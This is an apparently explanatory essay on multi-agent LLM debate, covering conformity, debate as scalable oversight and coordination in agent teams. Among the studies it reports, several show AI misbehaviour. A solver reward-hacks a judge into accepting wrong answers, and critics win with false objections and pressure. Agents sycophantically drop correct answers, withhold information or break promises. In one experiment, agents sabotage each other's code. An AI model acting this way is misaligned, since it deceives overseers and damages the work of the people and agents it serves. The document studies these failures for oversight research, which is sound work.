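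Suppose three agents each have a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so that each believes in the right answer at 0.6. If all three happen to answer correctly, the belief rises to 9/13, or 0.69. If all three are wrong, it falls to 6/13, or 0.46. On average 1.8 of the three answers will be right, so the expected belief after the round is:

(6 + 1.8) ÷ (10 + 3) = 0.6

The expected belief stays the same however long the debate lasts. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Individual debates drift towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

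The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it can see. This holds when copies of one model start with the same beliefs and all see each other. The proof also makes a stronger assumption, that agents update only by counting answers, so a wrong answer with a hopeless argument counts as much as a right answer with a proof. The theorem therefore describes agents that revise their beliefs without taking in each other's reasons, and it can't show that reasons are useless. GPT-4o already differs from these agents because it prefers right answers to wrong ones, and Qwen and Gemma differ because reasoning influences them.

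The experiments in the same paper only partly support its headline. They are evidence that debate rarely beats a vote, but not that a vote is generally much better. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the first answers averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. Nearly all of that gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two averages are within half a point. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote did better by about two points even without arithmetic.

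Choi and colleagues also tried to break the martingale. When they stopped agents from changing a right answer, accuracy after five rounds rose to about 83%, but doing this requires knowing the answer already. Two rules that steered agents towards the previous round's majority raised accuracy after two rounds of debate to about 76%, roughly what the vote had achieved with less work.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made two changes to debate. They started each debate from first answers chosen to differ as much as possible, and they trained agents to state well-calibrated confidence and take account of each other's. The modified debate beat both ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks. Their proof that diversity helps assumes that having more distinct answers never lowers the chance of success, which is close to its conclusion. The experiments are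 better evidence, and suggest that debate's failure to beat a vote isn't inevitable.

Individual agents can also improve without making the group more accurate. In the GPT-4o study, agents answered disputed questions correctly 42.2% of the time after reflection and 45.9% of the time after seeing their peers' reasoning. But a majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, and sharing the reasoning used 57% more tokens.

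Conformity alone could produce this pattern. Suppose three agents answer questions with two options, and each is independently right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If every dissenter then joins the majority, each agent is right 64.8% of the time, but the group's answer stays the same. Higher individual accuracy therefore doesn't show that any agent learned from an argument.

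### Losing the right answer without agreeing

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) describe a third possibility besides ignoring peers and following them. They ran teams of ten copies of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters for three rounds. Agents either read their peers' reasoning about the same problem, read reasoning about unrelated problems, or revised their own answer alone.

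On hard maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% after debate, 63.2% after reading unrelated reasoning and 61.0% after revising alone. Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7%, 31.3% and 48.3% in the same three conditions. Debate didn't significantly beat revising alone for any model on either benchmark, and it used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

The study reports that agents adopted the majority answer at a rate of up to 85.5%, and calls this sycophancy. But in the same setting, 90.1% of agents agreed at the end of the debate, compared with 81.7% when each had revised alone. Without a rate comparable to the 85.5% for agents working alone, we can't tell how much of the agreement came from peers.

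On maths, Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time after reading their peers. Yet agents agreed less after reading their peers than after revising alone (42.3% compared with 55.2%), so most of those that switched can't simply have joined a majority. The peers' messages seem to have disrupted the model's reasoning. This fits the view that models handle the text in their context badly, since a message can strongly affect an agent even when the agent doesn't use its content. The tight length limits, 350 tokens for a response and 140 for each peer's reasoning, may have made the disruption worse.

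### Disagreement explains more than topic or size

Batra and colleagues found that debate among Qwen agents, compared with reflection, raised unanimity by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 on public policy, more than on any kind of factual question. It made almost no difference on clear moral questions, where the agents already agreed. So the Qwen agents don't seem to defend opinions and give way on facts, which could have explained why positions stayed stable in Qian's debates about opinions but not in these findings.

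Model size is harder to rule out. Much of the evidence for conformity comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Qian used much newer and stronger ones. But GPT-4o often gave way too, and newer models did so both less and more often than its 29%. From the published counts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted a peer's answer in about 22% of the cases where it had been stable alone, and Qwen3-Plus in about 39%. No study here measures adoption while varying only model size and keeping the debates the same.

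The amount of initial disagreement explains much more. Of the GPT-4o agents that could have adopted a different answer from their peers, 960 (29.3%) did. They account for only 3.9% of all 24,500 first answers, because on most questions all five agents had agreed from the start. Qian's agents switched options in 4.1–5.2% of turns, a figure that also includes many turns between agents that agreed. An answer isn't the same unit as a turn, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the same behaviour can look stubborn or too compliant depending on whether a study counts agents whose peers already agreed with them.

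Agents also give way more often when more of their peers disagree with them. After seeing the answers of its four peers, a GPT-4o agent that had the right answer switched to a peer's wrong one 68.4% of the time when none of them agreed with it, and 6.3% of the time when three did. Wynn and colleagues also found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Many of Qian's debates had only two agents, so neither could face a majority.

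Prompt wording probably accounts for part of the remaining difference. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to "answer" again and 16.7% when told to "reconsider", with no peers in either case. Wynn and colleagues' standard prompt goes further, since it offers the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and asks for an updated answer. Qian's agents instead had to reply to a particular message and write out their own position, which gives them more of their own text to stay consistent with. Running the same agents and questions through both protocols would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

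### Whether quick adoption is a failure of uptake

An agent can copy a peer's answer without using the peer's reasons. If most changes of answer in debate happened this way, conformity and parallel monologue would both come from agents not using each other's reasons. Batra and colleagues found decisions that exist before the agent writes, which seems to support this explanation. But a model processes a peer's argument while reading it, so these early decisions may still depend on the argument. Batra and colleagues also found that a peer's reasoning has more influence than the bare answer, which suggests that the decisions often do depend on it.

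Hao and colleagues tested whether the quality of a peer's reasoning affects how often agents give way. They gave each agent a correct answer, presented as its own earlier answer, and then showed it one peer's wrong answer with different kinds of support. The table shows how often agents adopted the wrong answer.

| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
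| Answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The columns don't allow a fair comparison between models because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of giving way. The messages also differ in length. Within each column, though, reasoning about the actual question persuaded more agents than empty text did, so all three models respond to the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek was even less likely to adopt an answer accompanied by empty text than one stated as a bare claim, which is consistent with it noticing when an argument is missing.

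Agents are much better at responding to what a peer wrote than at checking whether it is right. In the GPT-4o debates, adding the peers' reasoning to their answers raised switches from wrong to right by 7.3 points, from 33.1% to 40.4%. It also raised switches from right to wrong by 7.7 points, from 24.4% to 32.1%. The reasoning made agents more willing to change their answers but no better at choosing when to, which is a different failure of uptake from ignoring what a peer wrote.

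Hao and colleagues used agents' first answers to predict which fifth of the agents were most likely to follow a peer, then gave those agents a prompt that encouraged independence. They adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy didn't detectably change.

Agents can give way to their peers without mentioning them. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates, Qwen referred to its peers in only about a fifth of its responses, in both early and late rounds, yet 98.9% of the groups that started divided ended unanimous. A reader could easily mistake those messages for parallel monologue, although many of the answers would have been different if the agents had worked alone.

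## What this means for debate as a way to oversee AI

In most of the debates described so far, the agents try to reach a better answer together. When debate is used for oversight, two strong models argue before a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, who decides which of them is right. Safety researchers hope this will let people supervise AI systems whose work they can't check unaided, a problem known as scalable oversight. If the debaters write parallel monologues, the judge gets little help in choosing between them.

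### How the game works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as an oversight method in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Developers would train a model by having it debate itself, and the trained model could then answer questions without a debate.

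The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Because each statement answers the one before, the debate follows a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant about both places, and the judge only has to assess the last claim.

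Debaters used for oversight therefore need to address each other and take up each other's points, but they don't need to revise their answers. Qian similarly distinguishes peers, who revise their answers to improve a joint result, from debaters, who give a judge competing arguments. Irving and colleagues even propose that a debater who switches to a new answer partway through should lose. So the finding that agents rarely change their options in debate is not an objection to using debate for oversight. Conformity is more of a problem, because if debaters all settled on the same wrong answer, as peers can, the judge would have no dispute to follow.

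### A claim that rests on eight steps

Suppose Ada tells a judge that closing the market street on Saturdays would cost the shops £100,000 a year. The claim rests on eight steps:

1. About 2,000 people shop there on a Saturday.
2. A quarter of them, or 500 people, come by car.
3. The car park behind the shops would close along with the street.
4. One driver in five, or 100 people, would therefore shop elsewhere.
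5. Each of them spends £20 a visit, so the shops would lose £2,000 every Saturday.
6. These people would not come on another day instead.
7. The closure would attract no new shoppers.
8. The shops trade on 50 Saturdays a year, which brings the loss to £100,000.

Step three is false because the plan keeps the car park open. If Ben attacks that step, the judge reads one line of the plan and rejects the claim. If all eight steps were true and Ben attacked the second, the judge would check only that step, and Ben would lose. One check is enough in both cases only if Ben has read all eight steps and attacked the weakest. Otherwise the judge learns nothing from Ben's silence about the other seven.

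Suppose Ben instead gives a separate speech about clean air and busy pedestrian streets in other towns. The judge then has two persuasive speeches and nothing to show where they conflict. To accept Ada's claim safely, the judge would have to check all eight steps. A judge with time to check only one, picked at random, would have a one-in-eight chance of finding the false step, and would otherwise have to go by which speech sounded better.

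Sometimes an opponent can tell that a result is wrong but can't immediately show the judge a single faulty step. Irving and colleagues describe a way to narrow the dispute. If there are eight steps, Ada states the intermediate result after the fourth, and Ben says which half contains the mistake. They then split that half the same way. Eight steps take three challenges (8 to 4 to 2 to 1) and 1,024 steps take ten, but the judge still checks only one step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that, for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the amount of the transcript a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

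Some protocols make replying part of the rules. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses one in which a model states a long computation claim by claim and a cross-examiner can stop it at any claim. The verifier then rules on that claim alone. Such protocols aren't guaranteed to work for every kind of argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) says the best existing protocol works for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions into subproblems, which roughly means that small errors in judging the parts don't change the overall answer. An argument that adds up many weak pieces of evidence may not contain a clear false step like the one in Ada's claim.

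### Judges who can't read the story

Experiments with free text have mostly tested a looser form of debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters read a science fiction story and argued for two different answers to a question about it. The judge, always a person, saw only the debaters' arguments and short verified quotations from the story. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which one expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time, and the judge asks questions.

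When the experts were people, many of them from a university debating team, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When the expert was GPT-4, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. Judges also rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 averaged 1.6, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters. GPT-4 also repeated itself more: 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people.

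So the debaters who engaged more with their opponents also helped the judge more, but they brought better evidence too, and the study doesn't show how much engagement and evidence each contributed. Michael and colleagues also examined the human debates that the judge got wrong, and noted in 21% of them that a debater had failed to respond to the other side. That is only about five debates, and they didn't analyse the correctly judged ones in the same way.

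In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results from language models on the same kind of question. They sampled up to 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These judges read whole transcripts, so the experiment didn't test whether ruling on one disputed step is enough. Replies may also have contributed little. When Khan and colleagues limited the debaters to quotations without arguments, language-model judges became more accurate. In this task, the judge mainly lacks the story, and a debater can supply the missing passage without replying to the other debater.

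### Whether more rounds help

Longer debates should produce better verdicts if rebuttal helps the judge, but they mostly haven't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but where the judge had the same information as the debaters, it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Three rounds of debate were not significantly better than one. Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges did best after one or two rounds, and that a weak judge, GPT-3.5, got worse after the second.

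Comparing three rounds with one is a fair test of whether rebuttal made a difference. The debaters wrote simultaneously, so a one-round debate contained no replies, while in three rounds four of the six speeches could answer the opponent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential turns, but that result is weaker evidence about rebuttal because, with three rounds, sequential turns only raise the number of speeches that can be replies from four to five.

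Letting the judge question the debaters between rounds hasn't helped either. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were equally accurate with or without these questions, and language-model judges did somewhat worse with them.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) comes closest to the comparison in the eight-step example. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, sometimes read a debate and sometimes read speeches for each answer, written by models that never saw each other's arguments. The questions were again about stories the judge couldn't read.

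| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speeches for one side | 68% |
| Speeches for each side, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Separate speeches for both sides, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides, without any replies, therefore accounted for seven of the nine points between the first row and the last. The other two may not come from rebuttal either, because the debaters and the other speakers had different training. One-round debates were also as accurate as two-round ones.

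These results don't show whether rebuttal was unnecessary or the debaters just didn't do it. GPT-4's low score for clash suggests that rebuttal was often missing in the earliest experiment. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also allow that it may have been missing, and note that extra rounds might help once debaters are trained to use them to rebut their opponent's previous claims.

Debaters may also rebut each other in ways the judge can't check. In a transcript that Arnesen and colleagues published, one debater argues that a family is travelling to colonise planets, and the other argues that they are travelling to make money. In the second round, each takes up the other's main quotation and says that the opponent's case is "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. The judge can't read the story, so it has little basis for deciding which debater has misread it.

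### When the judge can check the reply

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used coding and logic problems where the judge sees the whole task. One model proposes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic can, for example, name an input on which a program gives the wrong output.

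With the main prompts, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. One of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The critic made no detectable difference in the other two pairings.

In the three successful pairings, removing all later rebuttals left the judges' verdicts unchanged 94–99% of the time. The critic's first statement remained, though, and it already replies to a particular solution. In the earlier one-round debates, both sides wrote without seeing each other's statements. This evidence suggests that one reply aimed at the answer can help a lot and that further exchanges add little. On coding problems, adding a second independent advocate instead of a critic didn't close the gap.

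The judge still has to test the objection. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' reasoning to see how often they made their own check before reaching a correct verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who had read a critic did so for 91–100% of their correct verdicts. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did so for 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's view as testimony. The critics in both unsuccessful pairings were also no better than the judges at recognising wrong solutions. With only five pairings, it is hard to tell which problem mattered more.

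People may make better use of debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed judges three-round debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technical developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no gain. Guessing would score 50%, so more than half of that rise only brought them up to chance, and they were still far from reliable. Among the language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant.

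Very weak judges may do better if the two sides settle their differences first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judges but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to verify an agreement than to judge a debate. That would be useful only if the models reached agreement by resolving the disputed points rather than by one giving way.

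### Debaters trained to win

Nearly all of these debaters were ordinary chat models prompted to debate, but Irving and colleagues' argument is about models that have learned from winning and losing. Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, rewarding each speech according to how confident the judge would be in that side at the end. The trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate, although the reward did not depend on the judge being right.

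Arnesen and colleagues measured the use of evidence, and found that the trained model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. They also found passages that looked like refutation, but little sign that these influenced the verdict, and it isn't clear that the trained debaters rebutted more. Models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent didn't make the judge more accurate, and seemed to use less evidence as training went on. An opponent can therefore improve what a debater says even when neither debater answers the other very well.

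Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on hard maths problems. It played both a solver and a critic who had read the solution, and a smaller model, which stayed fixed, judged whether the final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each solution:

solver's reward = share of votes for the solution

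critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critic that stays silent about a flaw loses votes it could have won, so it has an incentive to reply, which peers usually lack.

Without a critic, the solver learned to win votes for wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to match the true answers for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not fall in the same way. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last of these (2.1 of 4.7 points). In preliminary runs, critics that were not trained alongside the solver did not help.

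The critics also changed. They often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward had overridden a prompt telling them to confirm correct solutions. Many of their objections named steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, so in those cases they were responding to what the solver wrote. But by then about three quarters of the solutions had the right answer, so critics that objected to nearly everything must have been objecting mostly to solutions with correct answers. Some of their objections were quibbles about how the problem was worded.

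Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tested whether letting the solver answer the critic helps. With the normal judge, this rebuttal made no difference. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to very short responses, debates with a rebuttal did best, those with only a critique came second, and having no critic was worst. This is the clearest evidence that a second reply can help, at least when the judge can do little checking of its own. The gain is hard to interpret, though, because these debaters often relied on pressure and false objections, which the researchers say isn't the behaviour they had hoped for.

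Opposed rewards don't guarantee honest criticism, because they reward whatever the judge believes. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer to keep the game balanced, and they expect critics to exploit the judge without some such measure. Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work they summarise, also trained debaters on maths problems. The solvers became more accurate, but the critics increasingly won with unfounded objections.

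### Whether the failures among peers carry over

The failures of peer debate count against debate for oversight as most researchers have tested it. The debaters are usually the same kinds of models working from prompts, with the same habits. Carro and colleagues instructed theirs to keep to an assigned position because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared one. A language-model judge may also be no better than a peer at evaluating arguments. If bad reasoning sways it about as much as good reasoning, as it did GPT-4o in Hao and colleagues' debates, the judge could understand a clear rebuttal and still pick the wrong side.

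On the other hand, debaters can lose the game by ignoring an objection, a penalty that peers in a discussion usually don't face. Many prompts for oversight debates also explicitly tell debaters to respond to each other. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) has debaters list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in the second round and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. An agent would have to engage with the other side just to follow these instructions. A critic who reads a single solution also has far less text to keep track of than an agent in a group discussion.

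How much opposed rewards help depends on why peers fail to respond. If they lack an incentive, opposed rewards address that directly, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' critics did stop conceding. If they handle their context badly, the rewards help only as far as training can teach them to read it better. The main remaining weakness seems to be a judge that takes objections on trust, which no reward for the debaters can fix. Such a judge rewards false objections as readily as true ones, so training produces more of both.

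An experiment with planted errors could show whether a debate fails because of the debaters or the judge. Researchers would write eight-step arguments, make one step false in half of them, and let the judge check only one step. The debaters would act as critics, some reading the whole argument and others only its conclusion. If those who read the whole argument seldom named the false step, the problem would be the debaters. If they named it reliably but the judge still did no better than with the other critics, the problem would be how the judge uses the criticism.

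## What this means for teams of agents that share work

Agents that share work can sometimes finish without responding to each other, whereas an agent in a debate fails at its task if it ignores the other side. If Ada counts the people who shop on the market street and Ben counts the cars, neither has to read the other's messages until someone combines the figures. But if Ada decides where the barriers go while Ben plans the bus route, Ada can make Ben's route impossible.

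Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment on finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a job that splits easily. A team of 45 agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, while the researchers assigned each independent agent a part of the code to search. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code where the independent agents had to look. Within the core code, the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw, so much of the team's advantage may have come from its freedom to choose where to search. An agent that missed a flaw also didn't damage the other agents' work.

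### How often agents ignore input or withhold information

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by Cemri and colleagues (2025), lists ways such teams fail. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a smaller set of just over 200 runs, 41.77% of failures came from how people had specified the system, 36.94% from misalignment between agents, and 21.30% from checking the result.

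*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST labels to its own agents' runs and reports that two types of misalignment are rare, with ignored input at 1.9% and withheld information at 0.8%. Actions that contradict an agent's stated reasoning are much more common, at 13.2%.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used the same definitions and found withheld information in 18.5% of conversations. The two figures probably have different denominators. The 13 rates in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* add up to 87.6%, so they look like shares of all failures, whereas the 18.5% is a share of conversations, each of which can have several labels. The tasks also differ, since the conversations behind the 18.5% included HiddenBench's hidden profiles, where withholding information does more harm than in most jobs.

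The same study trained its agents with rewards for sharing and using information. Afterwards, they ignored their teammates less often but withheld information in 18.7% of conversations, about the same as before. This partly supports the incentive claim, since the rewards changed how agents treated information they received. The study separately measured whether agents disclosed particular private facts, which is different from what the MAST label captures.

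MAST also comes from teams with a common coordinator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep a private context and pairs ignored input with a failure it calls "delegation without integration". It also lists the "silent lead", a more severe form of failing to ask for clarification.

### A designer and a programmer

Agents can also respond closely to each other and still ruin the work. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) paired a Designer that made suggestions with a Programmer that wrote C code. They tested 12 combinations of seven open models on one task, "Write a mathematical game of Fibonacci", for up to 10,000 iterations.

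Only one pair, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters, reached a correct solution and kept it. It had that solution in the first iteration, so its success can't be attributed to the conversation. In two other pairs, the Programmer's messages closely matched the Designer's wording, but the agents still moved away from the correct solution. Here, as in Lai's debates, shared wording is a poor sign that agents are making good use of each other's messages.

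The set-up probably made things worse. The Programmer's instructions allowed only code, with no comments or explanations, so it couldn't ask what the Designer meant. The vague task also let agents keep changing the game after they had a working version. The study used a single task and many small models, so it provides little evidence of how often stronger pairs would fail.

### Coding agents with overlapping jobs

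*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination more directly, with 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Two agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but in most tasks their code overlaps. In one example, both agents must change how the program saves images, one to make images editable and the other to add backups. Each agent sees only its own assignment, works on a separate copy of the code and can message the other at any time. Software then merges the copies and runs tests that neither agent has seen.

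Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent building both features. Forbidding messages made no significant difference to success, so poor conversation can't explain this gap by itself. The single agent could also read both assignments and see all the code, an advantage that would be hard to match through messages.

The messages did reduce merge conflicts, in which two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent opened with a plan and 51.5% of the others. Agents also mentioned specific line numbers more often in runs without conflicts. But agreeing on who edits which lines wasn't enough. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

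Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand to find the main cause:

- In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't carrying it out.
- In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check.
- In 26%, the agents failed to communicate their intentions, questions or progress.

Failures of uptake make up the largest group. Unanswered questions fall in the smallest, which accounts for 26% of the 50 runs. In one example, an agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?", got no reply, and both agents continued on assumptions that might not match. The smallest group also includes other breakdowns, so unanswered questions were the main cause in at most 13 runs.

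Asking more questions may not help either. Agents made 2.04 plans per question in runs that avoided conflicts, compared with 1.31 in runs that didn't. Khatua and colleagues treat questions as a symptom of trouble, which seems reasonable because an agent with a clear plan has less to ask.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Success should fall somewhat if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If every feature had the same independent chance of passing, 68.6% for two agents would imply about 83% for each feature, and therefore 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual results were lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder. These tasks were unusually easy for pairs, however, so the decline may differ on other tasks.

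Teams of newer models still fail, but mostly in a different way. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned many of them. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, agents got most changes into the shared program by rarely touching each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, even when the agents avoided conflict.

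Failing to talk is especially harmful when agents have conflicting instructions. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. They soon assumed the interference was deliberate and sabotaged each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of those, agents left notes that explained the conflicting orders and asked for a human to intervene.

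### Records that nobody reads in the AI Village

These experiments last hours, but the AI Village, a project by the research group AI Digest, has run for more than a year. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed it as an outside observer. The Village started with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 working eight hours a day. The agents share goals, such as reducing global poverty or running online shops, and can use a group chat, email and shared documents. Each agent has its own computer and memory file.

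Every 40 actions, an agent chooses which new notes to save in this file. Once the file has grown too long, the agent condenses it and works from the shorter version. Kozobarich writes that, as a result, an agent may forget what it has done and repeat it, or remember a conclusion without the doubts that came with it. Other agents can then copy an invented detail into their own documents and build on it.

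The agents write a lot down to prevent this, but they seldom reread it. They produce onboarding guides without pointing new agents to them, and relearn lessons they have already recorded. A tool for searching the Village's history hasn't solved the problem. This is parallel monologue in documents instead of conversation, because the agents write for future readers who don't read the documents.

Kozobarich doesn't count the repeated tasks, and the Village is not a controlled experiment, so it is mainly useful for showing how the problem arises over months. It also shows that storing information and using it are separate problems, since better memory would help only agents that try to look things up.

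### How large teams completed long proofs

Three projects in autumn 2026 succeeded with dozens or hundreds of agents. All used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. In September, Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a larger team that proved the theorem again. Between those two, the company Axiom published a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

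| | Fermat, September | Finite simple groups, October | Fermat, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days | 28.7 hours |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million | About 1.9 million |
| Starting plan | Simplified version of the 1995 proof | Blueprint with 108 milestones | 60 statements and 47 proved lemmas |
| Human direction | Occasional instructions | Engineers and mathematicians | None during the run |

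The September project is the most informative about coordination because it failed at first. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the statements to prove and their dependencies. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and others could use the graph to find unproved pieces that were ready to work on. The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them, so very few finished proofs were wasted.

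The before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the graph's effect, because the platform also sped up Lean and gave each theorem a description in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse existing results.

The November team did not use Prove2Me. One lead agent was told to split the problem and assign parts to 999 helpers, and the helpers were told to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database, and submitted proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them. The team was about nine times as fast as the September team and used a third as many output tokens. But it also had a newer model, a list of milestones, and lemmas from the earlier proof, so we can't credit the improvement to how it was organised.

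Axiom also began with a detailed division of the work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint they gave the agents, which had 108 milestones. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* that Axiom turned these milestones into about 380 tasks, which agents claimed through GitHub Issues, a public task list used by programmers. Some agents split theorems or searched for existing results, while others wrote proofs or reviewed statements. An agent that needed an unproved result could ask another agent to prove it.

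### What the proof checker made unnecessary

Suppose an agent needs the fact that n² + n is even for every whole number n. In an ordinary conversation, it would have to ask whether anyone had proved this, read the argument and decide whether to trust it. With Lean, it can use a peer's theorem without reading the proof or knowing who wrote it, because the software has already checked every step. When a partner claimed to have finished some code, CooperBench agents had no comparable check and couldn't look at the partner's copy.

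Lean doesn't check whether an agent has proved what the team needs. The peer might prove that n² + n is even *if n is even*. Lean would accept this proof, but the odd case would still be unproved. According to 机器之心, Axiom's agents repeatedly added unproved assumptions in this way, and the company had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on them. In the September project, a separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the standard Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

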